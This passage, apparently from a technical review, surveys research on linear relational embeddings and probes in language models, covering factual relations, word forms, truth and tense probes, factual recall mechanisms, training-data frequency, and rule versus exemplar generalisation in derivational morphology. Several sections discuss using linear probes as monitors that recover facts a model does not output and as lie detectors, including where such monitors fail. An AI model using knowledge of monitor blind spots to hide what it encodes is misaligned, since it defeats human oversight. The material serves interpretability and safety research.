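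Now replace the two answers with arbitrary ones, (7, −4) and (0, 5). A matrix with rows (7, −7) and (−4, 9) produces these exactly as well:

- For (1, 0), it gives (7, −4).
- For (1, 1), it gives (7 − 7, −4 + 9) = (0, 5).

It predicts (7, 1) for the new subject. If the third answer is arbitrary too, that prediction will be wrong except by luck. The fit to the first two subjects is perfect in both cases, so only the third shows which table of answers has a pattern.

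The same thing happens with any number of subjects as long as their vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Put the subjects' vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix *S*, and their answers as the columns of *O*. Then *S*ᵀ*S* has an inverse, and the matrix

*W* = *O*(*S*ᵀ*S*)⁻¹*S*ᵀ

satisfies *WS* = *O* whatever *O* contains. The vectors in GPT-J have several thousand entries, and the past-tense relation in the study covers 76 verbs. If the verbs' vectors are independent, one matrix can send all 76 to their correct past tenses, and another can send them to 76 randomly chosen capital cities.

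An LRE has less freedom than this because it is computed from the model's slopes rather than fitted to the answers. Hernandez and colleagues also fitted an ordinary linear regression to the same eight examples. The regression had more than enough weights to fit all eight, but it matched the model on new subjects less often than the LRE.

### Which relations passed

The data set covers 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, including capitals, musical instruments, the colours of fruit, the past tenses of verbs, and stereotypes about occupations. In GPT-J, faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations. Superlatives such as *easiest* scored about 93%, capitals 84%, athletes' sports 78% and people's occupations 41%. Changing the wording of the sentence moved these scores by at most five percentage points. Some of the test sets were small. For capitals, eight of the 24 countries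 served as examples, which left only 16 for testing.

At the other extreme, no linear method exceeded 6% for the chief executives of companies. GPT-J could name dozens of them correctly, so it had the information but did not retrieve it through a map of this form. The relations ranked similarly in two other models, with correlations of 0.85 for GPT-2-XL and 0.71 for LLaMA-13B, so the differences between relations are probably not specific to GPT-J.

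The result also depends on the layer tested. The map from athletes to their sports worked well from layer 7 to layer 17 and then abruptly stopped working, perhaps because later layers replace information about the subject with information about the next word. A test at a single layer could therefore miss a relation that is easy to read at another.

A high score shows that the model can read out an answer by a shared linear map, but not that it worked out the answer by a shared rule, as *walked* can be worked out from *walk*. Nothing about Miles Davis's name predicts the trumpet, so the model must have learned that fact individually, as it must learn *went*. The LRE starts from a middle layer, and the earlier layers may already have looked up the fact and added it to the vector. In line with this, maps that started from the subject's original token vector did much worse.

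That is still useful for monitoring. Hernandez and colleagues tested their maps on prompts designed to make GPT-J give a false answer, for example by twice stating that the capital of England is Oslo before asking for it. The model's top answer was correct in only 2% of 11,891 such prompts. When the researchers applied the map to the vector for the subject, such as *England*, the top answer was correct 54% of the time. In a second set of prompts, which instructed the model to repeat the false statement exactly, the figures were 3% and 63%. The model was copying a planted error, not deceiving anyone, but the experiment shows that a linear map can sometimes recover a fact that the model encodes but does not output. Each map covers a single relation, so anyone building such a monitor would have to know in advance which kind of fact the model might misstate, and the monitor would fail on relations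 like the one for chief executives.

### Word forms and irregular plurals

Word forms pass the test more convincingly than most other relations. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) repeated the experiment with a standard collection of word pairs. They could test 38 of its 40 categories, each of which has 50 pairs. They also tested whether the map needs its constant vector *b*. Without *b*, the model's final rescaling makes β unnecessary, so the approximation is *Ws*.

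| Model and relations | Faithfulness of *Ws* | Faithfulness of β*Ws* + *b* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 14 relations between word forms | 90% | 95% |
| GPT-J, all other relations | 40% | 61% |
| Llama-7b, plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese | 56% | 68% |
| Llama-7b, typical colours of things | 19% | 70% |

For word forms in GPT-J, the matrix accounts for nearly all of the performance. For facts and word meanings, the constant *b* adds much more. Because *b* is the same for every subject, it can't single out each subject's answer, but it can push the output towards the right sort of word, such as a colour. Xia and Kalita also tried adding *b* to the subject's vector without using the matrix, which scored 45% on colours but could not reproduce word forms.

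They tested Llama-7b in eight languages and conclude that the linear encoding of word forms does not depend on the type of language. They report plural scores for four of the eight, including Hungarian, which builds words from long chains of endings. The gap between the two kinds of map is again small there, at least compared with colours. But 56% is far below the 90% for English word forms in GPT-J, so the evidence that the map works equally well across languages is weak. All these scores come from the best layer in each run, so they are somewhat optimistic.

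Scoring only the first token can inflate results more for some endings than for others. If a model splits *consciousness* into *conscious* and *ness*, a map that only copies *conscious* is scored as correct. Xia and Kalita checked how often the linear map's top output was a whole derived word. For nouns in *-ness*, it produced the full word 7 times, only the stem 35 times and something wrong 6 times. For nouns in *-tion*, the counts were 23, 11 and 9. For plurals, all 42 outputs were complete and correct, so copying can't explain that result.

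In the paper's appendix, the matrix that turns *society* into *societies* also turns *child* into *children* and *woman* into *women*. A matrix that had learned only to add *-s* would not produce these irregular plurals. The result fits the idea that the model retrieves the irregular form in its early layers and then uses the same readout for regular and irregular words.

But these are selected examples of very common words, and the paper gives no separate score for irregular forms. Hernandez and colleagues also give no separate score for irregular verbs in their past-tense relation. Some of the eight pairs used to build the matrix may also have been irregular. As with probes, the direct test is to train on regular words alone and test on irregular ones, this time at each layer. If the scores for the two groups differed in early layers and converged later, the point where they converged would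 show roughly where the model had finished looking up the exceptions. Xia and Kalita also did not measure causality, but assumed that it would follow faithfulness, as it had in the earlier study.

### Tense and truthfulness in whole sentences

A monitor usually has to judge a whole statement instead of a single word. The relational test extends to this case if the statement replaces the subject and a question replaces the relation. For example, the statement might be "The capital city of Laos is Vienna" and the question might be whether it is true, with *True* and *False* as the possible answers.

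Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, give a precise definition that connects this to probes. Let *f*(*s*) be the model's final vector after the statement alone, and *f*(*s*, *q*) its final vector after the statement and the question. The model's score for an answer *y* is the product *f*(*s*, *q*)·*g*(*y*), where *g*(*y*) is a fixed vector for that answer. The relation is linear if some matrix *A* and vector *a* satisfy

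*f*(*s*, *q*) = *Af*(*s*) + *a*

for every statement, at least in the directions that affect the answers of interest. Substituting this into the score gives

*f*(*s*, *q*)·*g*(*y*) = [*A*ᵀ*g*(*y*)]·*f*(*s*) + *a*·*g*(*y*)

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the statement's vector, with weights *A*ᵀ*g*(*y*) and constant *a*·*g*(*y*). If the relation is linear, a probe can therefore predict the model's answer without anyone asking the question.

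Marconato and colleagues also prove that if two models give every possible next token the same probability after every possible text, then under certain conditions a relation is linear in both models or in neither. The main condition is that the relation must depend only on the parts of the vectors that influence the output. Training can distort the other parts in any way without changing the model's behaviour, so a probe that relies on them might work on one model and fail on another that behaves identically. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a probe that works on one real model will work on another, because real models never match exactly and the theorem concerns the final layer, whereas most probes read middle layers.

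In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from Google. They asked each model a question about thousands of sentences and recorded the probability it gave to each permitted answer. They then ran the model on the sentences without the question and trained a linear probe to predict those probabilities from the resulting vectors. The probe was trained to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. They kept a fifth of the sentences for testing. As a baseline, they trained the same probe on vectors shuffled among the sentences.

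In the middle layer of Llama, the probe closely reproduced the model's answers about tense (past, present or future) and truth. Its F1 score for matching the model's top answer was 0.95 for tense and 0.94 for truth, where 1 means perfect agreement. The shuffled baselines scored 0.36 and 0.49. The KL divergence was also very low, at 0.02 for tense and 0.04 for truth.

In Gemma, the probe usually picked the same top answer as the model, with F1 scores of at least 0.90 for both questions. But it reproduced the probabilities less well, with a divergence of 0.23 for tense and 0.42 for truth. A monitor that raises an alarm above a certain score depends on more than the top answer, so by this measure Gemma would be harder to monitor. The models differed much more on which of twenty languages a sentence was in, with agreement of 0.98 for Llama and 0.62 for Gemma, which was itself poor at this task.

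The effect of phrasing also depended on the model. Valer and colleagues asked about truth with the answers *True* and *False*, *Valid* and *Invalid*, or *Yes* and *No*. The choice of answers made almost no difference at any layer in Llama, but in Gemma it made a considerable difference in the early layers and little in the middle one, where agreement stayed between 0.90 and 0.92. When they asked the question about languages in Spanish or Italian, Gemma's scores fell by an average of 12.5 points, while in Llama only Italian had a noticeable effect, of 6.7 points. A designer who tests one phrasing at one layer could reach the wrong conclusion about a model.

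The choice of method mattered even more. Valer and colleagues also built LREs for the same questions, but these came close to the trained probes only for truth. They could not approximate either model's answers about tense, even though a trained probe could read tense easily. The scaling factor, β, may be part of the reason. The best value for tense in Llama was 5, the highest the researchers tried, while Xia and Kalita had used 7. The LREs also required a different prompt. An LRE's failure is therefore weak evidence that a relation is non-linear, and a trained probe with a proper control is a better basis for ruling out a linear monitor.

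The truth probe has two limits that matter for safety. Valer and colleagues drew its training and test sentences from the same collection, so the scores don't measure how well it would work on a new kind of statement. The probe also learned to predict Llama's answers, which it matched with an F1 score of 0.94, while both the probe and Llama matched the true labels at 0.86. When a model is mistaken about a statement, a probe trained on its answers will tend to repeat the mistake.

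## Why some relations are linear and others are not

In GPT-J, a linear map reproduces most capitals but hardly any chief executives. The model has to learn both kinds of fact one by one, so a rule for capitals can't explain the difference. Research on factual recall suggests that a model first retrieves a subject's attributes and adds them to the subject's vector, and that its later layers then select the attribute needed to complete the sentence. A linear map that starts from this enriched vector only has to make the selection, so its success depends partly on which attributes the model has already added.

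### Looking up attributes and selecting one

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that an MLP works like a memory. Leaving out constants, its output for a vector *h* is

MLP(*h*) = *f*(*h*·*k*₁)*v*₁ + *f*(*h*·*k*₂)*v*₂ + …

where each key *k* comes from the first weight matrix, each value *v* comes from the second, and *f* replaces negative numbers with zero. The better *h* matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the MLP adds to the residual stream.

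The researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and collected the 25 pieces of text that activated each key most strongly. Graduate students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers the pattern was often a shared last word, such as *substitutes*, and in the upper layers it was more often a topic, such as television shows. A typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of each individual value. One answer therefore usually draws on many entries, which makes the memory less like a list of verbs and their past tenses than its name suggests.

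In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model retrieves a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the subject's token vectors. This lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then repeated the noisy run while restoring one internal state at a time. Restoring the vector of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLP's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

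A small edit to one MLP matrix can also change a fact, for example by making the model place the Space Needle in Paris. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that these tracing results only very weakly predict whether an edit will succeed. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stored the original fact.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the process through to the answer in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", their account runs as follows:

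1. The MLPs in the early and middle layers add attributes of Beats Music to the vector of its last token.
2. Attention carries information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention at that last token extracts *Apple* from the subject's vector.

To test the first step, they decoded the subject's vector into tokens and checked how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose to nearly half in the later layers. For the American footballer Joe Montana, the tokens included *NFL*, *quarterback* and *retired*. Cancelling the updates from the early MLPs cut the share by about 88%, while cancelling those from attention cut it by less than 30%.

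For the third step, they decoded what attention added at the end of the prompt. In 68.2% of queries to GPT-2 XL, the model's final answer was the top word in at least one layer's addition. That answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention did more than copy the most prominent attribute.

However, lookup and selection are not completely separate. In 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the answer. Selection can also work by addition. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "subject heads", which promote a subject's attributes regardless of the question, and "relation heads", which promote many possible answers to the question. In a prompt about the capital of France, for example, subject heads might promote *Paris* and *French*, while relation heads might promote *Paris* and *Rome*.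 *Paris* would score highest because both kinds of head promote it.

### Two theories of storage

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, worked out how many facts the weights can hold. Suppose each subject has a random vector *e* of length 1 and each answer a random vector *u*. One matrix can store all the pairs as a sum:

*W* = *u*₁*e*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*e*₂ᵀ + …

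To retrieve the first answer, multiply by *e*₁:

*We*₁ = *u*₁(*e*₁·*e*₁) + *u*₂(*e*₂·*e*₁) + …

The first product in brackets is 1. The others are close to 0, because random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, so the result is closer to *u*₁ than to any other answer. Nichani and colleagues prove that a *d* × *d* matrix can store roughly *d*² such pairs. The number of facts a one-layer transformer can store grows in proportion to its number of weights, and it can store them in its attention weights, its MLP or both.

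This is pure lookup storage. The map is linear, but *e*₁ contains no information about the first answer, so a probe trained on some subjects would be useless for the rest.

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) show what can change when the model learns the subjects' vectors too. The vector for a subject can then become a sum of its answers:

*s* = *A*₁*a*₁ + *A*₂*a*₂ + …

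Here *a*₁ is the vector for the subject's answer to the first relation, and the matrix *A*₁ maps it into a part of the space that holds the answer to that relation for every subject. A small MLP selects the part for the relation in the prompt. With *N* subjects and *R* relations, the vectors need only about *R* log *N* entries.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, assigning the answers at random so that each was as arbitrary as the past tense *went*. With 16 relations, perfect recall required vectors with 128 entries if the model could learn them, and 512 if they were fixed at random values. The researchers then fitted a linear map for each relation and tested it on subjects left out of the fitting. The maps recovered the answers almost perfectly from the learned vectors, but did no better than chance with the fixed ones.

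A linear map can therefore work on new subjects even when the facts follow no rule, because the model records the subjects' answers in a shared format. In another test, the researchers froze the trained network, drew a new set of random facts and calculated subject vectors that would encode them in the same format. The network answered many of the new questions correctly, so it had learned a general way to select an answer.

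When the vectors were too small to hold everything (24 to 48 entries, with 16 relations), 78 to 84% of the errors were the right subject's answer to a different relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance.

The evidence from pretrained models is less direct. Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on five such models to predict the answer's first token from the subject's vector, and tested them on new subjects. The probes worked best about 50 to 80% of the way through the network and less well at the input, as expected if earlier layers fill in the subject's attributes. On Wikipedia facts that the models could recall, the probes ranked the right token first 53 to 55% of the time in the three models tested. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 14 to 18%. These results show that the subject's vector contains information about the answer, but not that the models use it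 in this form.

The two theories may describe successive steps. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that lookups in the early and middle layers could produce the sort of vector that Ravfogel and colleagues describe, and that later layers then select from it.

### Frequency in the training data

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested whether relations become linear when their facts appear often in the training text. For 24 factual relations, they counted how often each subject appeared together with its answer, such as *France* with *Paris*. For OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, whose training data are public, they counted at eight points during training. For GPT-J, they had counts only for the whole data set.

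They then built an LRE for each relation and measured its causality. Causality correlated more strongly with the average number of co-occurrences (*r* = 0.82) than with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the answers alone (0.59).

Average causality was above 0.9 for relations whose subjects and answers co-occurred in the training text more than about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. This held throughout training in the OLMo models, so relations with frequent facts were already linear early on. A statistical model could also use LRE scores to estimate how often an answer occurs in the training text, and its estimates were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time.

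The thresholds are averages over whole relations, so they don't show how often a particular fact must appear in training. Some relations were linear even below the thresholds. Merullo and colleagues measured frequency but didn't vary it, so frequent facts may be easier to read for some other reason, such as being about countries. Three models are too few to show whether larger models need less exposure.

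One exception shows that a model can recall facts well without a good linear map. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the linear map's causality score was only 44%. Stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average in the training data.

Irregular verbs also tend to be frequent, but frequency only preserves *went* as an exception and doesn't make it more predictable from *go*. When a fact is frequent, its answer can more often be recovered with a linear map built from other subjects. If word forms behave the same way, an LRE for the past tense should do better on *went* and *said* than on *wrung*, and a test limited to common irregular verbs would overstate how well the LRE handles exceptions. This is a prediction, because Merullo and colleagues studied only facts.

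### The entity lens

Rohweder and colleagues looked for an explanation in the subject's vector. They built LREs for 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B and found a faithfulness of 87.5% for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father. They then tried to predict these differences with a method they call the entity lens, which estimates what a model is ready to say about a subject before anyone asks a particular question. For Russia, it works as follows:

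1. Give the model the words "Russia is known for" and save the vector *s* for *Russia* at layer 17.
2. Do the same for several other countries, which gives the vectors *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on.
3. For each of these countries, compute the Jacobian *J*ᵢ, the slopes that relate the country's vector to the model's final vector.
4. Average *J*ᵢ(*s* − *s*ᵢ) over the countries and decode the result into a ranking of every token in the vocabulary.

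The subtraction removes much of what Russia shares with the other countries, which should leave associations such as *vodka* and *Kremlin*. The researchers then checked how highly the lens ranked the model's answer to the real question. The median rank was about 7 for capitals, 5,000 for fathers and 32,000 for chief executives. Across the 28 relations, the lens score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness, although it was calculated without the relation's wording or any of its answers.

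Rohweder and colleagues attribute the result to salience, meaning how readily a subject evokes the answer. To check this, they let the model write freely about each subject and counted how often the correct answer appeared. The 
country appeared for 96% of cities, the capital for 29% of countries, and the father for 11% of people. This measure correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens put the correct answer in its top five, though the comparison covered only 14 relations.

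Rohweder and colleagues also separated the constant vector in an LRE from the term that depends on the subject. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which the model named both cities correctly. The LRE for capitals gave the right answer for 12 of them. When the researchers replaced its subject term with the one from the LRE for largest cities, it still named 12 capitals. The constant alone named none. The subject term seems to supply facts about the country, while the constant seems to steer the output towards a capital. Subject heads and relation heads add their contributions in a similar way.

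The same experiment is weak evidence that rarity matters within a relation. The LRE for capitals was right for seven of the nine countries in the original data set, but for only five of the 13 that the researchers added, which are rarer in text. For Morocco and Ivory Coast, its output was *Paris*.

The correlation of 0.74 is less reliable than it looks. In six other models it ranged from 0.43 to 0.69, and in one of them, Qwen3 8B, changing the wording of the neutral prompt moved it between 0.24 and 0.73. The researchers also chose each LRE's layer and scaling factor on the same subjects they used to score it. Within a relation, the lens poorly predicted which individual facts an LRE would get right, with a median correlation of 0.24.

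Frequency was more weakly correlated with faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B (0.46, measured by how often subjects and answers co-occur) than with causality in the earlier study by Merullo and colleagues (0.82). The studies used different models, measures and ways of counting, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the lower one is a reason not to treat frequency as the whole explanation.

### The number of possible answers

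The LRE for the gender of a first name was 29 percentage points more faithful than its lens score predicted, even though few people are known chiefly for that attribute. The LRE for a landmark's continent exceeded its prediction by 24 points. Both relations have very few possible answers, and a map that only has to choose between two answers can succeed with a weak signal. It may succeed without any signal if one answer dominates. Merullo and colleagues left out the landmark relation because 74% of its answers are Antarctica.

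Faithfulness was lower than predicted for relations in which nearly every subject has its own answer, chosen from hundreds. The shortfall was 38 points for fathers, 30 for mothers and 26 for chief executives. But the number of answers doesn't fully explain faithfulness, since every country also has its own capital. Across all 28 relations, the average number of subjects per answer correlated with faithfulness at only 0.36.

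In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the linear map for each relation to the subjects of all the others. Several maps worked on relations they had not been built for. For example, the maps for the gender that people associate with an occupation and with a university degree overlapped. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or the country connected with something, rather than separate relations. Sometimes the overlap was only in spelling. A map for the first letter of a word also worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

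A detector for lying also chooses between only two answers, so its task is at the easy end of this scale. High accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for capitals, and the designer should compare it with the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. The detector may also respond to a broader property than the designer intended, such as whether a statement is false, and would then flag honest mistakes.

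### Faults in the data set

Scoring only the first token of an answer causes some of the differences between relations. The names of 29 of the 69 universities in the data set begin with *University*, and OLMo-3-7B gave that token for 54 of 91 people. An LRE could match the model on all 54 without any information about where they studied.

A similar fault affected the scores for the birth and election years of American presidents. OLMo's tokeniser puts a separate space before a number, so both the model and the LRE predicted a space every time, and faithfulness was 100%. After Rohweder and colleagues corrected this, faithfulness fell to 74% for birth years and 79% for election years. With the faulty scores for these two of the 28 relations, the main correlation would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74.

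The model may also take a name to mean something else. For an actor called Rolf Thommessen, the lens's top token was *whistlebl*, apparently because a law firm named Thommessen is known for its work on digital whistleblowing. For the star *rho01 Cnc*, the lens produced words about machining, which uses the abbreviation CNC. Ambiguous names could explain part of the difficulty with constellations, though OLMo-7B usually identified constellations correctly when given examples.

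Another problem is that the 87.5% for capitals comes from a sample of only eight countries, and the LRE matched the model on seven of them. The 7.5% for fathers comes from far more people, but it measures agreement with the model's answer whether or not that answer is correct. Some of the disagreement may come from cases where the model had not learned the father's name.

### Thresholds for safety-relevant concepts

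The studies of facts suggest only that a stored, arbitrary fact can be linearly readable if it is frequent and salient. A probe that works on new cases may therefore be reading the results of lookups. If so, it will miss any case for which the model stores nothing or uses another format.

None of these studies measured a frequency threshold for refusal, truthfulness, deception or hidden triggers. Merullo and colleagues left non-factual relations for later work because they are much harder to count. A program can search for *France* near *Paris*, but a text can describe a lie without using the word, or use the word when nobody is lying. The entity lens needs a named subject, such as a person or a country, so it can't be applied directly to these concepts. We therefore can't use the figure of 1,000 co-occurrences to estimate how many examples of deception a model must see before a probe can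 detect it.

By analogy, a behaviour that training repeats thousands of times, as may be the case for refusals, should be easier to detect with a probe than one that depends on a handful of examples. Researchers could test this by training copies of a model on different numbers of examples of the same behaviour and measuring how many it takes before a probe works on cases outside the probe's own training data.

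## How to test whether a model generalises from rules or stored examples

A language model that refuses a dangerous request it has never seen may be applying a general rule about danger, or it may be refusing because the request resembles others it learned to refuse. Both mechanisms lead to refusal here, but they can differ on a dangerous request that closely resembles permitted ones. Word forms are useful for developing a test that distinguishes them, because researchers can invent words that no model has seen and count how often each real word occurs in the training data.

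### Why regular cases can't decide the matter

English turns adjectives into nouns with *-ness* or *-ity*. Adjectives ending in *-ish* take *-ness*, as in *selfishness*. A speaker who applies this rule to the invented adjective *friquish* will produce *friquishness*. A speaker who has no rule but remembers many adjectives will produce the same word by analogy, because the remembered adjectives most like *friquish* also end in *-ish* and all take *-ness*.

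*Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) points out that subject–verb agreement is so regular that rules and analogy with stored examples predict the same behaviour. Earlier studies had nonetheless treated consistent agreement in language models as evidence of rules. A useful test needs a pattern that varies. Adjectives in *-ive* are suitable because some favour *-ity* (*sensitivity*) and others *-ness* (*assertiveness*). A rule treats every adjective that fits its description alike, while analogy depends on which remembered adjectives are most similar. The test words must also be invented, as in the wug test.

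### Invented nouns in *-ity* and *-ness*

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-J with two much simpler programs whose mechanisms are known. An earlier version of their paper (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) explains how both programs work.

The rule learner is Albright and Hayes's program, which was also used in the past-tense tests. It compares pairs of words, turns what they share into a narrow rule, and merges narrow rules into broader ones. It scores each rule by how often the rule is right. For a new word, the program applies the highest-scoring rule that fits.

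The exemplar model has no rules. It stores every adjective with its noun and compares a new adjective *c* with all of them by sound. Its score for *-ness* is

*n*₁ sim(*c*, *e*₁) + *n*₂ sim(*c*, *e*₂) + …

where *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on are the stored adjectives that have a noun in *-ness*, and sim measures similarity. It calculates a score for *-ity* in the same way and chooses the higher one. In the type version, every *n* is 1. In the token version, *n* is the number of times the noun occurs in the training data, so frequent nouns have more influence. The rule learner also has a type and a token version.

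The experiment had five steps:

1. Train both programs on the adjectives in *-able*, *-ish*, *-ive* and *-ous*, and their nouns, from the Pile, the public collection of text on which GPT-J was trained.
2. Invent 50 adjectives with each ending, such as *tegornable* and *cormasive*. Check that neither the adjective nor either possible noun occurs in the Pile.
3. Have each program choose a noun for each adjective.
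4. Give GPT-J the same adjectives in 12 different prompts. Each time, count the noun to which it assigns the higher probability as its choice.
5. Calculate how often each program makes the same choice as GPT-J.

| Ending | Different nouns in the Pile (*-ity* / *-ness*) | Rule learner, types | Rule learner, tokens | Exemplar model, types | Exemplar model, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 11,081 / 1,034 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
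| *-ish* | 0 / 1,502 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| *-ive* | 4,508 / 2,438 | 0.658 | 0.662 | 0.622 | 0.688 |
| *-ous* | 1,372 / 2,450 | 0.657 | 0.613 | 0.610 | 0.703 |

For the two regular endings, the programs always made the same choices, so they matched GPT-J equally well. For the two variable endings, the token-based exemplar model matched it best.

The programs make different predictions for the invented adjective *pepulative*. The rule learner predicts *-ity* because it applies a rule that adjectives in *-tive* take *-ity*. The type-based exemplar model also predicts *-ity*, because 88 nouns from adjectives in *-lative* end in *-ity* and only 27 in *-ness*. But one of the closest neighbours is *manipulative*, and the Pile contains *manipulativeness* 1,544 times and *manipulativity* only 26 times. This difference in frequency leads the token-based exemplar model to predict *-ness*,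 which GPT-J also predicts.

The overall differences were small. For *-ive*, the token-based exemplar model scored 0.688 and the token-based rule learner 0.662, a difference of about one word in 50 that was not statistically significant. For *-ous*, the same exemplar model beat the better rule learner by about two words in 50, which was significant. The type-based exemplar model did worse than the type-based rule learner on both endings, so storing examples helped only when combined with token counts.

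Hofmann and colleagues go too far in concluding that their results rule out the possibility that GPT-J forms all these nouns by rule. The results count against one particular rule learner, and even the best program disagreed with GPT-J on about 30% of the variable words, compared with 50% for random guessing. Both programs also use only the sounds of words, while GPT-J can use their spelling and meaning.

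### Frequency effects on regular words

A model might still use rules for regular endings and analogy for variable ones, much as Pinker and Prince proposed for people. Hofmann and colleagues tested this by looking for effects of frequency on regular nouns. If a model forms *selfishness* by rule, it doesn't need to store the word, so the word's frequency in training should have no effect.

They extended the test to ten adjective endings and selected real adjectives for which only one of the two possible nouns occurs in the Pile. They measured GPT-J's confidence in that noun as

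log P(noun that occurs) − log P(noun that doesn't)

and compared nouns that occur up to ten times with nouns that occur more than 100 times. Confidence was higher for the frequent nouns with every ending and every prompt. This was true even of *-ish*, *-less*, *-ed* and *-ing*, which almost always take *-ness*.

The effect was larger for endings with more variation. The researchers measured variation by entropy,

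*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share of adjectives with a given ending that prefer *-ness*. Entropy is 0 if all of them choose the same suffix and 1 if they divide equally. It explained 75% of the variance in how much confidence rose with frequency. Analogy predicts this pattern. When all the neighbours agree, a strong memory of the particular noun adds little, but when they disagree, it can decide the matter.

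GPT-J had also learned details about individual words. For 89.5% of 48,995 real adjectives, it preferred the noun that was more common in its training data. It did so for 84% of adjectives ending in *-ive*, although only about 65% of the nouns formed from them end in *-ity*, so the adjective's ending alone cannot explain the result.

This is good evidence that GPT-J stores regular nouns, but weaker evidence that it has no rule. Training raises the probability of words that occur in the text, so *selfishness* would become more probable even if the model also had a rule for adding *-ness*. The results contradict a theory in which regular forms are never stored, but the model could still store *selfishness* and use a general mechanism for *friquishness*.

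### Counting words or occurrences

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native English speakers to choose nouns for the invented adjectives. The type-based exemplar model matched the speakers' majority choice most often, at 76% for *-ive* and 64% for *-ous*. GPT-J matched the majority choice 63% and 50% of the time, and GPT-4 44% and 40%.

The researchers argue that people generalise from the number of different words that follow a pattern, while the models are influenced by how often each word occurs. The token versions of both programs also matched GPT-4 better than the type versions did. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-J from 2021, so current models may behave differently.

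Another comparison supported the same conclusion. People tend to find a rare word such as *precancellation* familiar because they know its parts. Among 2,835 rare words, people rated those with recognisable parts as more familiar than the others, but GPT-J gave them slightly lower probabilities.

If safety training works like this, a thousand copies of one example could affect a model's response to new requests more than a varied set of examples that each appear less often. Developers who count only distinct examples would then misjudge what the model has learned.

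### German articles

German articles can be used to test this with real words, because the same form of "the" can be correct for different grammatical reasons. *Der* is correct for a masculine subject, as in *der Mann* ("the man"), but also for a feminine noun in the dative case, as in *mit der Frau* ("with the woman"). A model using a grammatical rule would work out the gender and case and then choose the article, whereas a model relying on memorised associations might link various contexts directly to *der*.

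Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, tested six models with up to 3.2 billion parameters. They calculated how a model's weights would have to change for it to use a different article in one combination of gender and case. They then trained a small network to reduce many such calculations to a single direction of change, meant to leave every other combination unaffected. They moved the model's weights slightly in that direction and checked which articles became more probable.

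In one test on GermanBERT, a change meant to replace *der* with *die* for masculine subjects also made *die* more probable for feminine nouns in the dative and genitive, where *der* is correct for another reason. The standardised effect was 0.30 for masculine subjects, 0.16 for the feminine dative and 0.12 for the feminine genitive, but only 0.01 in sentences chosen to contain no articles. Other effects did follow grammatical rules, but Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations.

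The probabilities usually changed by less than one percentage point, because the researchers limited the edits to avoid damaging the model. The largest model, a version of LLaMA, showed less of this spillover, so the result may not extend to much larger models.

They also compared the 1,000 weights that each change affected most. Among changes that swapped the same two articles, the greatest overlap between any two averaged 75 to 90%, depending on the articles. In a control group with different articles, it averaged 39%. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because even a model that chose articles by a perfect rule would need some of the same weights to produce the word *der* each time.

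### Irregular verbs in Spanish and Japanese

Some irregular patterns are much easier for models to learn than others. The Spanish verb *poner* ("to put") has the irregular stem *pong-* in *pongo* ("I put") and throughout the present subjunctive, as in *ponga*, but the regular stem *pon-* in the rest of the present tense. In *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026) trained five kinds of small transformer on verbs with and without this pattern.

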